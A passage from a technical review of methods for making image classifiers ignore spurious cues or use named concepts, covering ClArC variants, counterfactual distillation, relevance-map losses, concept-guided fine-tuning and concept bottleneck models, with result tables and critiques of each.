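These papers test their own methods, mostly with plenty of training images. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison under much harder conditions. For most datasets, they trained a ResNet-18 on only 800 images and used another 200 to choose settings (validation). In the symmetric version of a dataset, the cue agreed with the class in 98 per cent of the images. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half the images of one class and 2 per cent of the images of the other. The rare combinations, comparable to cows on sand, had only eight training images each.

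They used five image collections:

- Squares consists of artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the cue.
- Smiling and Blond are portraits, with the opacity of a watermark and the person's gender as cues.
- Camelyon17 shows tissue with or without cancer, and the cue is a colour cast that depends on the hospital.
- Follicles shows ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and the cue is their size. Its 1,507 images keep their natural proportions.

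The comparison includes P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and two standard methods that do not use explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and cue. Group DRO gives more weight to the combinations with the highest loss.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. For example, if replacing grass with sand stops the network from classifying an image as "cow", the teacher still labels the altered image "cow", and CFKD adds it to the training set.

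The scores below are average group accuracies. Delzer and Bender computed the accuracy separately for each combination of class and cue and took the mean:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
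| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

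CFKD was best in six of the nine cases, and RR-ClArC had the second-highest mean. This is good evidence for RR-ClArC, because neither Delzer nor Bender helped develop it. It is weaker evidence for CFKD, because both had co-written earlier work on that method. CFKD's teacher was also a network trained on images without the spurious correlation, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. A team would have to get that information from a person judging thousands of altered images.

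The lead also depends on the measure. When methods are compared only on their worst combination of class and cue, CFKD was best in four cases, RR-ClArC in three, and Group DRO and DFR in one each. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it works best with images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images, most of which the network had already memorised.

RR-ClArC needs someone to record which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to replace these group labels with a method that clusters images by the features the network used. It gave usable labels in only five of the nine cases, mostly after they drew the clusters by hand. In one case, only 20 per cent of the images assigned to a rare group belonged there. With the automatic labels, RR-ClArC's score fell from 68.7 to 57.0 on symmetric Smiling and from 79.8 to 68.8 on Follicles, below the uncorrected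 network. On symmetric Squares it rose from 79.6 to 86.8, although the labels were nearly perfect, so label errors do not explain all of the variation.

Much of it probably comes from the validation images. Each rare group except Follicles had only two, so a single image could change the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. RR-ClArC has many settings, including λ, the layer and the type of vector, and small changes in them had large effects. If a poor version of the network has a 20 per cent chance of classifying each rare image correctly, about four in 100 such versions would get both images in a group right by luck and look perfect on that group.

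On symmetric Smiling with automatic labels, the version ranked twelfth on the validation images would have done about as well in the test as the best version with true labels, but it was not selected. The cow team can reduce the risk of missing a good version by trying fewer settings and reserving more of its 50 photographs of cows on other ground for validation, though it then can't use those photographs in the final test.

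### Why the concept loss can fall while grass still matters

A concept vector can become outdated if the backbone changes during training, so RR-ClArC freezes every layer up to the one with the vector. Freezing these layers doesn't work with the prototype loss, which can only fall if the backbone changes.

Gupta and colleagues tested how quickly the vector becomes outdated. Over 199 steps of training on ColorMNIST, the reported concept loss fell from 105.98 to 9.51, but it was 20.61 when they recomputed the vector. The reduction was therefore 81 per cent when measured with the new vector, rather than 91 per cent with the old one. Updating the vector regularly changed the final accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, so they kept it fixed. A fixed vector is reasonable for two or three rounds of training, but Delzer and Bender sometimes needed more than 200 with RR-ClArC, and an unfrozen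 backbone could change much more in that time.

Another problem is that a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the cow score is 10 / (1 + exp(−k(x − 0.5))), where x is the amount of grass and is 0 or 1 in most photographs. With k = 4, the gradient at x = 1 is 4.2, and removing all the grass lowers the score by 7.6. With k = 20, the gradient is only 0.009, but removing the grass lowers the score by 10. Training could reduce the concept loss by making this curve steeper, because the steep part lies at amounts of grass that few photographs show. P-ClArC and A-ClArC avoid this problem because they make large changes to the amount of grass.

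The classifier can also keep using the cue through directions that the concept vector misses. Suppose grass raises two activations by 1 each, one for blades and one for green, but the concept vector is (1, 0), which covers only the blades. A head with weights (3, 4) has a squared dot product with this vector of 9. If training changes the weights to (0, 7), the loss is zero, but grass still raises the cow score by 7, as it did before.

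This probably happened in some of Dreyer and colleagues' networks. For ISIC, RR-ClArC reduced the average size of VGG-16's sensitivity to the hidden message by 97 per cent, but accuracy was still only 57.0 per cent on images with the message, compared with 74.3 per cent on clean ones. In EfficientNet-B0, the sensitivity to collars fell to almost zero, but relevance maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output, still assigned 21.3 per cent of the total to the collar, down from 26.1 per cent. A network with a low concept loss therefore still needs to be tested on images that break the usual link between concept and class, such as cows on sand.

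### Making the classifier use a concept

The results so far all concern classifiers that should ignore a concept. To make a classifier use a concept such as "horns", Gupta and colleagues propose the reversed loss 1 − |cos(g, v)|. Because of the absolute value, this loss can also be low when the concept affects the score in the wrong direction. If the horn vector is (1, 0) and the gradient of the cow score is (−5, 0), the loss is zero, its minimum, even though horns lower the cow score. The task loss would normally correct this if horns predict cows in the training images, but it may do so only weakly if the network already classifies those images correctly by grass. Using 1 − cos(g, v), where g is the gradient of the cow score, would remove the ambiguity.

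The reversed loss is also too strict, because it reaches zero only if nothing except horns affects the output. If a team wants to promote both horns and udders, and the two concept vectors are at right angles, the sum of the two losses can't fall below about 0.59. Reversing the squared product would not work either, because the network could increase the product without limit by scaling up its scores.

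Gupta and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the reversed loss. The closest experiment uses a network that separates a photograph into surface colours and lighting. They trained it so that each output responded less to changes in the other property, and the error for surface colours fell from 0.066 to 0.059. This supports the general approach but does not show whether a classifier can learn to rely on a chosen concept.

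The main evidence comes from Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), who take a different approach in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train a finished network to respond correctly when someone edits a concept in its activations:

1. They train a probe q, a small classifier that predicts the concepts from the activations z. This requires concept labels for only a small set of images.
2. For each image, they choose concept values c′, for example by setting some of the predicted concepts to their true values. They then search for new activations z′ that minimise λL(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term measures how much the probe's answer differs from c′, and the second is the distance from the original activations.
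3. They pass z′ through the head and train the head to predict the correct class from it. The backbone and the probe stay fixed.

If the network classifies a cow as a horse and someone changes "horns" from 0 to 1, the head should output "cow". With a linear probe and one edited concept, the smallest change to the activations that produces the new value is along the probe's weight vector. This boundary vector may differ from the direction in which the activations change when an image contains horns.

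Laguna and colleagues measured success by how much predictions improved after edits with true concept values. On chest X-rays, edits did not help the original network but clearly helped the retrained one. Retraining also improved predictions made without edits, raising the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.808. An AUROC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking of images by the presence of a finding. Extra training to predict the concepts on the same images gave 0.785, so the additional data alone do not explain the gain. On other datasets, the AUROC without edits did not improve. It stayed at 0.996 on animal photographs and fell slightly, from 0.879 to 0.873, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images.

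Their experiments also show that a network can represent a concept better without using it more. On synthetic data, training the network to predict the concepts raised the AUROC for detecting them from 0.716 to 0.784. But when the listed concepts did not fully determine the class, edits helped this network less than the original one.

The evidence that a classifier can be made to use a concept is much weaker than the evidence that it can be made to ignore one. Dreyer and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Delzer and Bender all tested suppression on images in which the spurious cue no longer predicted the class. Laguna and colleagues mainly show that the head responds to edited activations. In the cow classifier, changing the "horns" value by hand would correct some mistakes, but the classifier might still not use horns to classify an ordinary photograph of a cow on a beach. The method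 also trains the head to use any listed concept that predicts the class, which would include "grass" if a team listed it.

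## Cost functions that reward looking at the regions where concepts appear

A team can also write a concept loss without a concept vector. Grass and cows occupy different parts of a photograph, so a mask that marks where the cow is can separate them even if every cow in the collection stands in a meadow. Training then compares the mask with a relevance map, which shows what contributed to the output. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) gives the general form of the loss as

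d(Φ(x), M(x)),

where Φ(x) is the relevance map for image x, M(x) is the mask and d is a measure of how much they differ.

### Penalising the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the simplest kind of map, the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Someone marks the irrelevant pixels of an image with A = 1 and all others with A = 0. Training then minimises

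task loss + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)² + λ₂ Σ θ²,

where x_d is pixel d, ŷ_k is the predicted probability of class k and θ stands for the network's parameters. The middle term grows when small changes to the irrelevant pixels affect the output. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant pixels. These gradients should be small anyway when the network is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be.

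They tested the loss on DecoyMNIST, the digits with a misleading grey patch. An ordinary network classified 99.6 per cent of the training images correctly but only 55 per cent of the test images. When the patches were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, matching that of the same network on digits without patches. They recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the task loss are of similar size. Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁ if the validation images contain the same misleading cue.

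A pixel gradient describes only tiny changes, like the gradients behind the losses on concept vectors. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, point out that an imperceptible change to an image can alter its gradient drastically. They therefore penalise the largest gradient near each training image:

max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖.

Here m marks the irrelevant pixels, ξ is a change of limited size, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so only irrelevant pixels change. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random changes, searching for the worst one, or calculating an upper limit. Their method beat the best earlier ones by an average of six percentage points, and marking 20 per cent of the training images was enough to suppress the misleading cues.

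### From the background to the whole object

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, replaced pixel gradients with a relevance map designed for vision transformers. One term of their cost function pushes relevance outside the object towards 0. Another, the reward that Ross and colleagues had avoided, pushes relevance inside it towards 1. The first term has a weight of 2 and the second only 0.3, partly to leave the network free to concentrate on specific features of the object.

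They briefly retrained finished networks on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Across seven networks, accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard networks tend to get wrong. On average, it also rose by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied angles and on varied backgrounds, but fell by 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Automatically generated masks worked about as well as masks drawn by people.

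However, a mask of the whole cow doesn't distinguish the horns from the hide. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) keeps most of this procedure but replaces the object masks with masks of named concepts.

### Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning step by step

The method first builds the masks and then retrains the network:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
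2. GroundedSAM, which combines Grounding DINO with a model that traces outlines, looks for these concepts in 30 images of each class. A concept must appear in more than 15 per cent of them (the occurrence rate). The concept outlines must also overlap sufficiently with the outline of the object. This spatial coverage is the shared area divided by the combined area, and the threshold is 20 per cent.
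3. GroundedSAM outlines the remaining concepts in every training image. The method merges the outlines into a single mask S, which is 1 wherever it found at least one concept and 0 elsewhere.
4. A technique called AttnLRP computes the relevance map. It starts from the class score and works backwards through the network.
5. The network trains for 50 rounds on a cost that compares the map with the mask.

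In a vision transformer, attention weights determine how much information passes between image patches. Elisha and colleagues give the backward step from layer ℓ to the layer before it as

Φ_i^(ℓ−1) = Σ_j A_ij Φ_j^(ℓ) / (Σ_k A_kj + ε),

where Φ_i is the relevance of patch i, A_ij is the attention weight between patches i and j, and ε prevents division by zero. Each patch's relevance is thus split among the patches of the earlier layer in proportion to the attention weights. If a patch has a relevance of 0.6 and half of its attention weight belongs to a patch of grass, the grass receives 0.3. The total stays almost the same from layer to layer, which is the main reason Elisha and colleagues prefer this technique to gradients.

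The cost has two terms for the map, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

L_concept = −(average of log Φ_p over patches inside the mask)

L_non-concept = −(average of log(1 − Φ_p) over patches outside the mask)

A third term, L_cls, is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the class it currently predicts. The total is

0.8 × (0.5 L_concept + 1.2 L_non-concept) + 0.2 L_cls.

The third term, L_cls, is meant to preserve the network's predictions and needs no class labels, but it also reinforces mistakes. If the network misclassifies a cow on sand as a camel, L_cls makes it more confident in "camel".

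Because the method merges all concepts into one mask, the loss does not depend on which of them the network uses. Suppose the mask covers one patch of horns and one of udder, with relevances of 0.2 and 0.9. L_concept is 0.86, and swapping the two values does not change it. Large concepts also dominate the average. If a spotted coat fills 40 patches and the horns fill two, the horns account for less than 5 per cent of the weight.

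The two thresholds would not keep "grass" out of the mask either. Grass appears in 95 per cent of the cow photographs, so it easily passes the first. The second applies to all of a class's concepts together. Suppose the cow fills 30 per cent of the picture, the outlines of its parts cover 20 per cent, and grass covers another 40 per cent. The overlap is 20/70, or 29 per cent, which is enough to pass. Elisha and colleagues regard some surroundings as useful evidence, such as water for a duck. If the classifier has to recognise ducks on land, someone should read the list and delete such concepts before training.

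In the experiments, the second threshold removed nothing, because every concept that passed the first also passed the second. The filtering left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was 27.92 per cent with these thresholds and 26.01 per cent with no filtering. Looser thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent gave 25.13 per cent, worse than no filtering, so it is unclear how much the exact values matter.

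### Results on shifted images

Elisha and colleagues used 1,500 training images, again three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, but they needed 30 images per class to check the concepts. They retrained three vision transformers (ViT-B, DINOv2 and DeiT-III) and one convolutional network (ConvNeXt-V2). They tested the networks on images unlike the training data, including ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and sculptures.

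The size of the improvement differs between tables. The figures below are all for ViT-B, and the starting values for the main results come from the project page of *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026).

| Table in the paper | ImageNet-A, before and after | ObjectNet, before and after | ImageNet-R, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 13.26%, 27.76% | 33.26%, 54.28% | 30.26%, 48.47% |
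| Concept masks compared with object masks | 16.09%, 26.05% | 35.12%, 42.29% | 33.81%, 36.69% |
| Removal of individual loss terms | 16.09%, 24.11% | 35.12%, 42.29% | 33.81%, 36.34% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since the standard deviation of the main ImageNet-A result over five random choices of training classes was only 0.14 points. The starting values also differ, so the tables may describe different versions of ViT-B or different ways of testing it.

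In the main results, all four networks also score between 27.7 and 27.9 per cent on ImageNet-A, although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs ranges from 81 to 87 per cent. In a separate table that splits the results by class, ViT-B scores 23 to 25 per cent and ConvNeXt-V2 scores 31 to 33 per cent. Every table shows an improvement, but for ViT-B a gain of 8 to 10 points on ImageNet-A is a safer estimate than the 14.5 points in the main results.

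### Which part of the loss does the work

To test whether concepts matter, Elisha and colleagues repeated the training with masks of whole objects. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B reached 24.12 per cent accuracy with object masks and 26.05 per cent with concept masks, so object masks gave about four fifths of the gain that concept masks did. On ObjectNet the difference was 0.6 points, within the usual variation between runs. Concept masks had their clearest advantage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with 82.57 per cent against 80.25 per cent.

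They also removed the terms of the loss one at a time. The table below sets their results for ViT-B beside those that Chefer and colleagues had published four years earlier for object masks:

| Version of the loss | ImageNet-A, concept masks | ImageNet-A, object masks (2022) | ImageNet-R, concept masks | ImageNet-R, object masks (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 16.09% | 16.0% | 33.81% | 33.8% |
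| All terms | 24.11% | 24.1% | 36.34% | 36.3% |
| No reward inside the mask | 24.10% | 24.1% | 34.37% | 34.3% |
| No penalty outside the mask | 19.14% | 19.1% | 35.13% | 35.9% |
| No term for the network's own prediction | 17.96% | 17.9% | 34.29% | 34.2% |
| True class instead of the predicted one | 21.35% | 21.5% | 34.56% | 35.5% |

On ImageNet-A, rewarding relevance on the concepts made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from the penalty outside the mask, which made the network rely less on the rest of the image. On ImageNet-R, the reward accounted for most of the small gain. This is plausible because drawings often have plain backgrounds, which leave little for the penalty to suppress.

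The two ImageNet-A columns never differ by more than 0.15 points. Elisha and colleagues built on the earlier code and followed the same training protocol, but their masks, relevance maps and loss formulas are all different, so the shared code does not obviously explain such a close match. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer not to count the newer columns as separate evidence about concept masks.

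The comparison with object masks is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts' meaning. Concept masks differ from object masks in size and shape, and they can include surroundings. A useful control would give each cow a mask the same size as its concept mask but made of arbitrary pieces of the animal. If this worked equally well, the gain wouldn't depend on the names of the concepts.

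Errors in the masks matter, as they do in surrogate labels. *From Attribution to Action* reports that masks from off-the-shelf segmentation models can be imprecise and may reduce accuracy. Ghitu and colleagues found that the quality of the annotations was more important than their number.

### Is a better map only a better-looking map?

All these losses train the explanation itself. After retraining with concept masks, the overlap between ViT-B's relevance maps and hand-drawn object outlines rose from 62.9 to 68.2 per cent. This is weak evidence that the network now relies on the object, because the loss directly rewards maps like these.

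Training can improve a network's map without changing what the network relies on. For example, a transformer's activations for a patch of cow hide can also encode the grass below it. If the output depends on that patch, the map may highlight the cow while the network still uses the grass. With gradient maps, training can also make the output less sensitive to small changes in the training images without altering its response to larger ones.

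Accuracy on shifted images is better evidence because the loss doesn't include it. Retraining used no images from ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, and a change that affected only the maps would not raise accuracy on either. Accuracy improved just as much for classes left out of retraining. Averaged over the four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the 500 classes with training images and by 8.0 points for the others. On ObjectNet, the gains were 6.1 and 6.5 points.

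This result makes it likely that retraining changed how the networks classify images, but it weakens the claim that they learned to use the named concepts. The omitted classes had no masks, so the networks could learn about their concepts only through parts shared with other classes, such as wings. A simpler explanation is that the networks learned to ignore surroundings in general, which also fits the finding that the penalty outside the mask matters most.

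This tendency is a disadvantage for classes that people also recognise partly by context. Chefer and colleagues found that their method's effect varied considerably between classes, and they suggest this as one reason.

### Giving each concept its own region

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, avoid merging the masks. Their network, the Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model, computes a separate map for every concept:

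e_c(p) = w_c · F(p) + b_c.

F(p) is the activations at position p, and the network learns a vector w_c and a number b_c for each concept c. The concept's score is the average of e_c(p) over all positions, and a linear head computes the class from these scores. The network therefore uses the map e_c to compute the class, whereas AttnLRP reconstructs a map afterwards.

Even so, a position on the horns may contain information from elsewhere in the image. Yan and colleagues therefore use three losses on the annotated regions:

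- Matching takes the average activations inside the region for "horns" and trains them to resemble the vector for "horns" more than the vector for any other concept.
- Grounding raises the values of the "horns" map inside the region and lowers them outside it.
- Perturbation blurs the horns in one copy of the image and similar-sized parts of the same animal in other copies. It trains the "horns" score to drop more in the first copy.

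The main part of the perturbation loss is log(1 + exp(0.25 − (Δ_control − Δ_target))), where each Δ is the change in the concept score after blurring a region. If blurring the horns (the target) changes the score by −2 and blurring the flank (the control) changes it by −0.3, the loss is 0.21. If both change it by −0.3, the loss is 0.83. Two further terms push the score down when the horns are missing and keep it steady when another part is missing.

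Yan and colleagues trained the model with different combinations of these losses. They measured how often a window around the strongest point of the map includes the right region. They also measured how often removing that region lowers the concept score more than removing another part of the object, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. PACO-LVIS is a collection of photographs of everyday objects with labelled parts.

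| Losses on the regions | CUB birds: map in the right place | CUB birds: removal test | PACO-LVIS: map in the right place | PACO-LVIS: removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% | 39.9% | 57.1% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% | 44.4% | 77.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% | 83.6% | 78.2% |

The results on the bird photographs strongly support the objection to training on maps. Matching and grounding corrected almost all the maps but hardly changed how much the scores depended on the right part of the bird. Perturbation alone did the reverse. On the celebrity portraits of CelebA, however, matching and grounding alone did make the scores depend more on the right part of the image, raising the result of the removal test from 76.1 to 90.8 per cent.

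The perturbation loss has a milder form of the same problem, since it trains the model on a task much like the removal test. Yan and colleagues reduced the similarity by filling the removed regions in the test with a plain average colour instead of a blur. Class accuracy on the birds barely changed, from 86.2 per cent without the three losses to 85.9 per cent with them. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training ones, so this result doesn't show whether the model would be more accurate on unusual backgrounds.

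This training can work with regions marked on a small share of the images. With concept labels and regions for 200 of 3,994 training photographs of birds, the maps were in the right place 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent for the best of twelve competing concept-layer models with its usual training data. The measure is lenient, though, because its window covers 90 × 90 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or 16 per cent of the area. On most of the datasets, a map can pass with its strongest point just outside the region.

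### Concepts that have no region

Some concepts have no particular location in an image. Yan and colleagues define no region for "young", "bald" or "blurry" in portraits, or for the size, shape and main colour of a bird, which leaves 278 of the 312 bird concepts with a region. Age in the BFFHQ faces, the lighting of a scene, the brightness of an X-ray and the colour cast that reveals which hospital an image came from affect the whole image or the whole object, so a mask can't separate them from the evidence the classifier should use.

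Similarly, in the coloured digits, the red of a red zero lies on exactly the same pixels as the zero, so a mask that includes the digit lets the network use both, and a mask that excludes the colour also excludes the digit. For such concepts, the team needs a concept vector or training images that vary the property independently of the class.

Other concepts have a region that the software fails to find. Elisha and colleagues report that GroundedSAM detects parts less reliably when they fill under 2 per cent of the image, such as the beak of a distant bird. Horns on a distant cow could easily be that small. If GroundedSAM missed them, the merged mask would mark them as background, and the loss would penalise the network for using them. The language model also occasionally proposes concepts that nobody could outline, such as "aggressive behaviour" for a lion.

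## Rebuilding the network around a layer of named concepts

A concept layer can have a unit for a concept such as "young", which can't be outlined in a portrait. Training such a unit takes one label per image and no mask.

Koh and colleagues build a concept layer by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to one unit per concept, and the head sees nothing else. If g(x) stands for the concept scores of image x and f for the head, the predicted class is f(g(x)). The cost for one image is

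L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j),

where y is the true class and c_j the true label for concept j. L_Y and L_C measure the errors in the class and in the concept scores.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of fitting the two parts:

- **Independent:** the backbone learns to predict concepts from images, and the head separately learns to predict classes from the true concept labels.
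- **Sequential:** the backbone learns the concepts first, and the head then learns from the backbone's predicted scores.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimising the cost above. With λ near zero this gives an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

Suppose the backbone is poor at detecting horns and outputs 0.3 for horned cows and 0.1 for hornless ones. An independently trained head has learned only from zeros and ones, so it treats 0.3 as "probably no horns". A sequentially trained head can learn that 0.3 is good evidence of horns. Joint training can also adjust the backbone's scores to suit the head, for instance by raising the "horns" score for hornless cows. This may improve accuracy, but the score then no longer indicates whether a cow has horns.

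The 2020 experiments used knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis from 10 clinical concepts, and the CUB birds with their 112 concepts. The X-ray column gives the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Training | X-rays: error in the grade | Birds: species wrong | Birds: concept labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
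| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3%, with linear classifiers on its activations |

The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The network with this layer needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network's accuracy. The layer did reduce accuracy on the birds, but joint training recovered most of the loss.

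The low concept error for birds does not show that each unit detects the concept it is named for. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a unit for "black wings" could get most of its labels right by recognising species with black wings, such as crows.

Koh and colleagues also derive when a concept layer should help. In a simplified setting where everything is linear and the training set is very large, they compare the independent model's error with the ordinary model's, leaving out the part that no model could avoid. The ratio is at most

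((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the noise in the class and concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept labels a tenth as noisy as the class labels, the ratio is at most 0.1. If both are equally noisy, it is at most about 0.5. The formula assumes that the concepts are sufficient for the task, which is often the hard part.

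The training order matters more once people start correcting scores. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate when all ten were replaced, because its head was trained on true values. A joint model with a small λ of 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, evidently because its scores no longer meant what their names suggest.

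In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background and changed the pairing for the test images. The ordinary network got the species wrong in 62.7 per cent of test images, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the three concept models. They attribute this to many species sharing each concept, so that the concept appears on many backgrounds during training.

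This protection would be weaker for cows. Animals with tails appear on every kind of ground, but in a collection of farm animal images, the "udder" label may apply almost only to cows, which appear mostly on grass. The "udder" unit could then learn to detect grass for the same reason the original classifier did.

### Converting a trained network

Retraining a whole network with concept labels is expensive. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) converts a finished one in three steps:

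1. Find a concept vector for each concept in the backbone's activations, usually from positive and negative images.
2. Project an image's activations onto each vector to get its concept scores. This is the calculation that gave 3.6 as the amount of grass in the earlier photograph.
3. Keep the backbone and the vectors fixed, and train a linear head on the scores. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, so that each class depends on only a few concepts.

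Label-free versions replace the example images with surrogate labels. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) outlines the best-known one, Label-Free CBM. A language model lists concepts for each class, and a filter removes unsuitable ones. CLIP then measures how similar every training image is to every concept, and the method uses these similarities to fit a linear projection from the backbone's activations to concept scores. The last step again trains a sparse head. The method takes very little human work, but CLIP's mistakes carry over into the concept scores.

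Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, changes the network less. It replaces a normalisation layer, which ordinarily rescales each activation separately. The new layer first computes W(a − μ), where μ is the average of the activations and W is a matrix that makes them uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. It then rotates the axes so that images of each concept score as high as possible on that concept's own axis. Formally, the rotation maximises

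Σ_j q_j · m_j,

where m_j is the average whitened activation of the positive images for concept j, and the axes q_j have length 1 and stay at right angles to one another. Training alternates between updating the network for its normal task and updating the rotation.

The head can use every axis in this layer, including the unnamed ones. With 512 activations and three concepts, 509 axes remain unnamed. If the "grass" axis were set to zero, the network could still use grass through the other axes.

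Whitening also forces the axes to be uncorrelated across the training images. If cows with udders mostly stand on grass, accurate scores for "udder" and "grass" would be correlated, so at least one of the two axes must score its concept inaccurately. The method is better suited to inspecting a layer than to guaranteeing which concepts determine the output.

### Using concepts the network has already learned

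A list written in advance may contain concepts that the backbone can't detect, or omit ones that it needs. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* therefore builds the list from the network's own activations:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network, rewrites the activations a as a longer list h in which most numbers are zero, and then reconstructs a from h. Its training cost is ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|h_j|, where â is the reconstruction. Ideally, each entry of h responds to one property.
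2. The method discards entries that are rarely active, as long as the reconstructed activations still work almost as well for classification.
3. A language model that accepts images, GPT-4.1, receives ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that don't, and proposes a name. The method merges entries whose names mean nearly the same thing.
4. GPT-4.1 labels each named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, which it receives in grids of 25.
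5. A new concept layer learns from these labels on the frozen backbone, and a sparse linear head learns the classes from its scores.

The paper builds the concept layer from new units trained on labels for each name. Using the autoencoder's entries directly would be simpler, but a name is only a guess about what an entry detects. Training on labels makes it more likely that the "horns" unit detects horns, although the labels can still be wrong.

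To compare models fairly, the paper counts how many concepts each decision uses. A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight, and the count is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions, ignoring signs, make up 95 per cent of the total. If five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.8 and 0.2 to "cow", the count is four, because the largest three add up to only 90 per cent.

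The table gives accuracy in per cent when this count averages five, and the mean accuracy over limits from five to 30. The method with detector labels is Srivastava and colleagues', changed so that it searches every image for every concept:

| Model | Birds, 5 concepts | Birds, 5 to 30 | Skin lesions, 5 concepts | ImageNet, 5 concepts | ImageNet, 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Free CBM | 58.1 | 71.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
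| Detector labels | 69.1 | 72.3 | 64.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Network's own concepts | 73.7 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| Original network | 76.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

The network's own concepts did best throughout, and their advantage was largest when each decision could use only a few concepts. But they still scored three to seven points below the original network. Antonio De Santis, the lead author, acknowledges this in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026): "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours."

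The new concept layer also predicted its concepts better than the one with detector labels, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.62 on the birds. But each model was judged against its own automatic labels, so these scores show that the labels are learnable and consistent, not whether they are correct. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

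The list extracted for the cow classifier may well include "grass", but the method does nothing to discourage the classifier from using it. The new head learns from the same photographs and will give "grass" a large weight if grass predicts cows.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts its concepts from what the backbone has learned. A language model names and scores them, and an algorithm selects some. The method then rebuilds each image's representation from a few of the selected concepts and trains a linear classifier on the result.

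### Contributions that add up exactly

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead insert a sparse autoencoder into FaCT, the network whose class scores are exact sums of concept contributions. The later layers therefore receive only the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs from the concepts.

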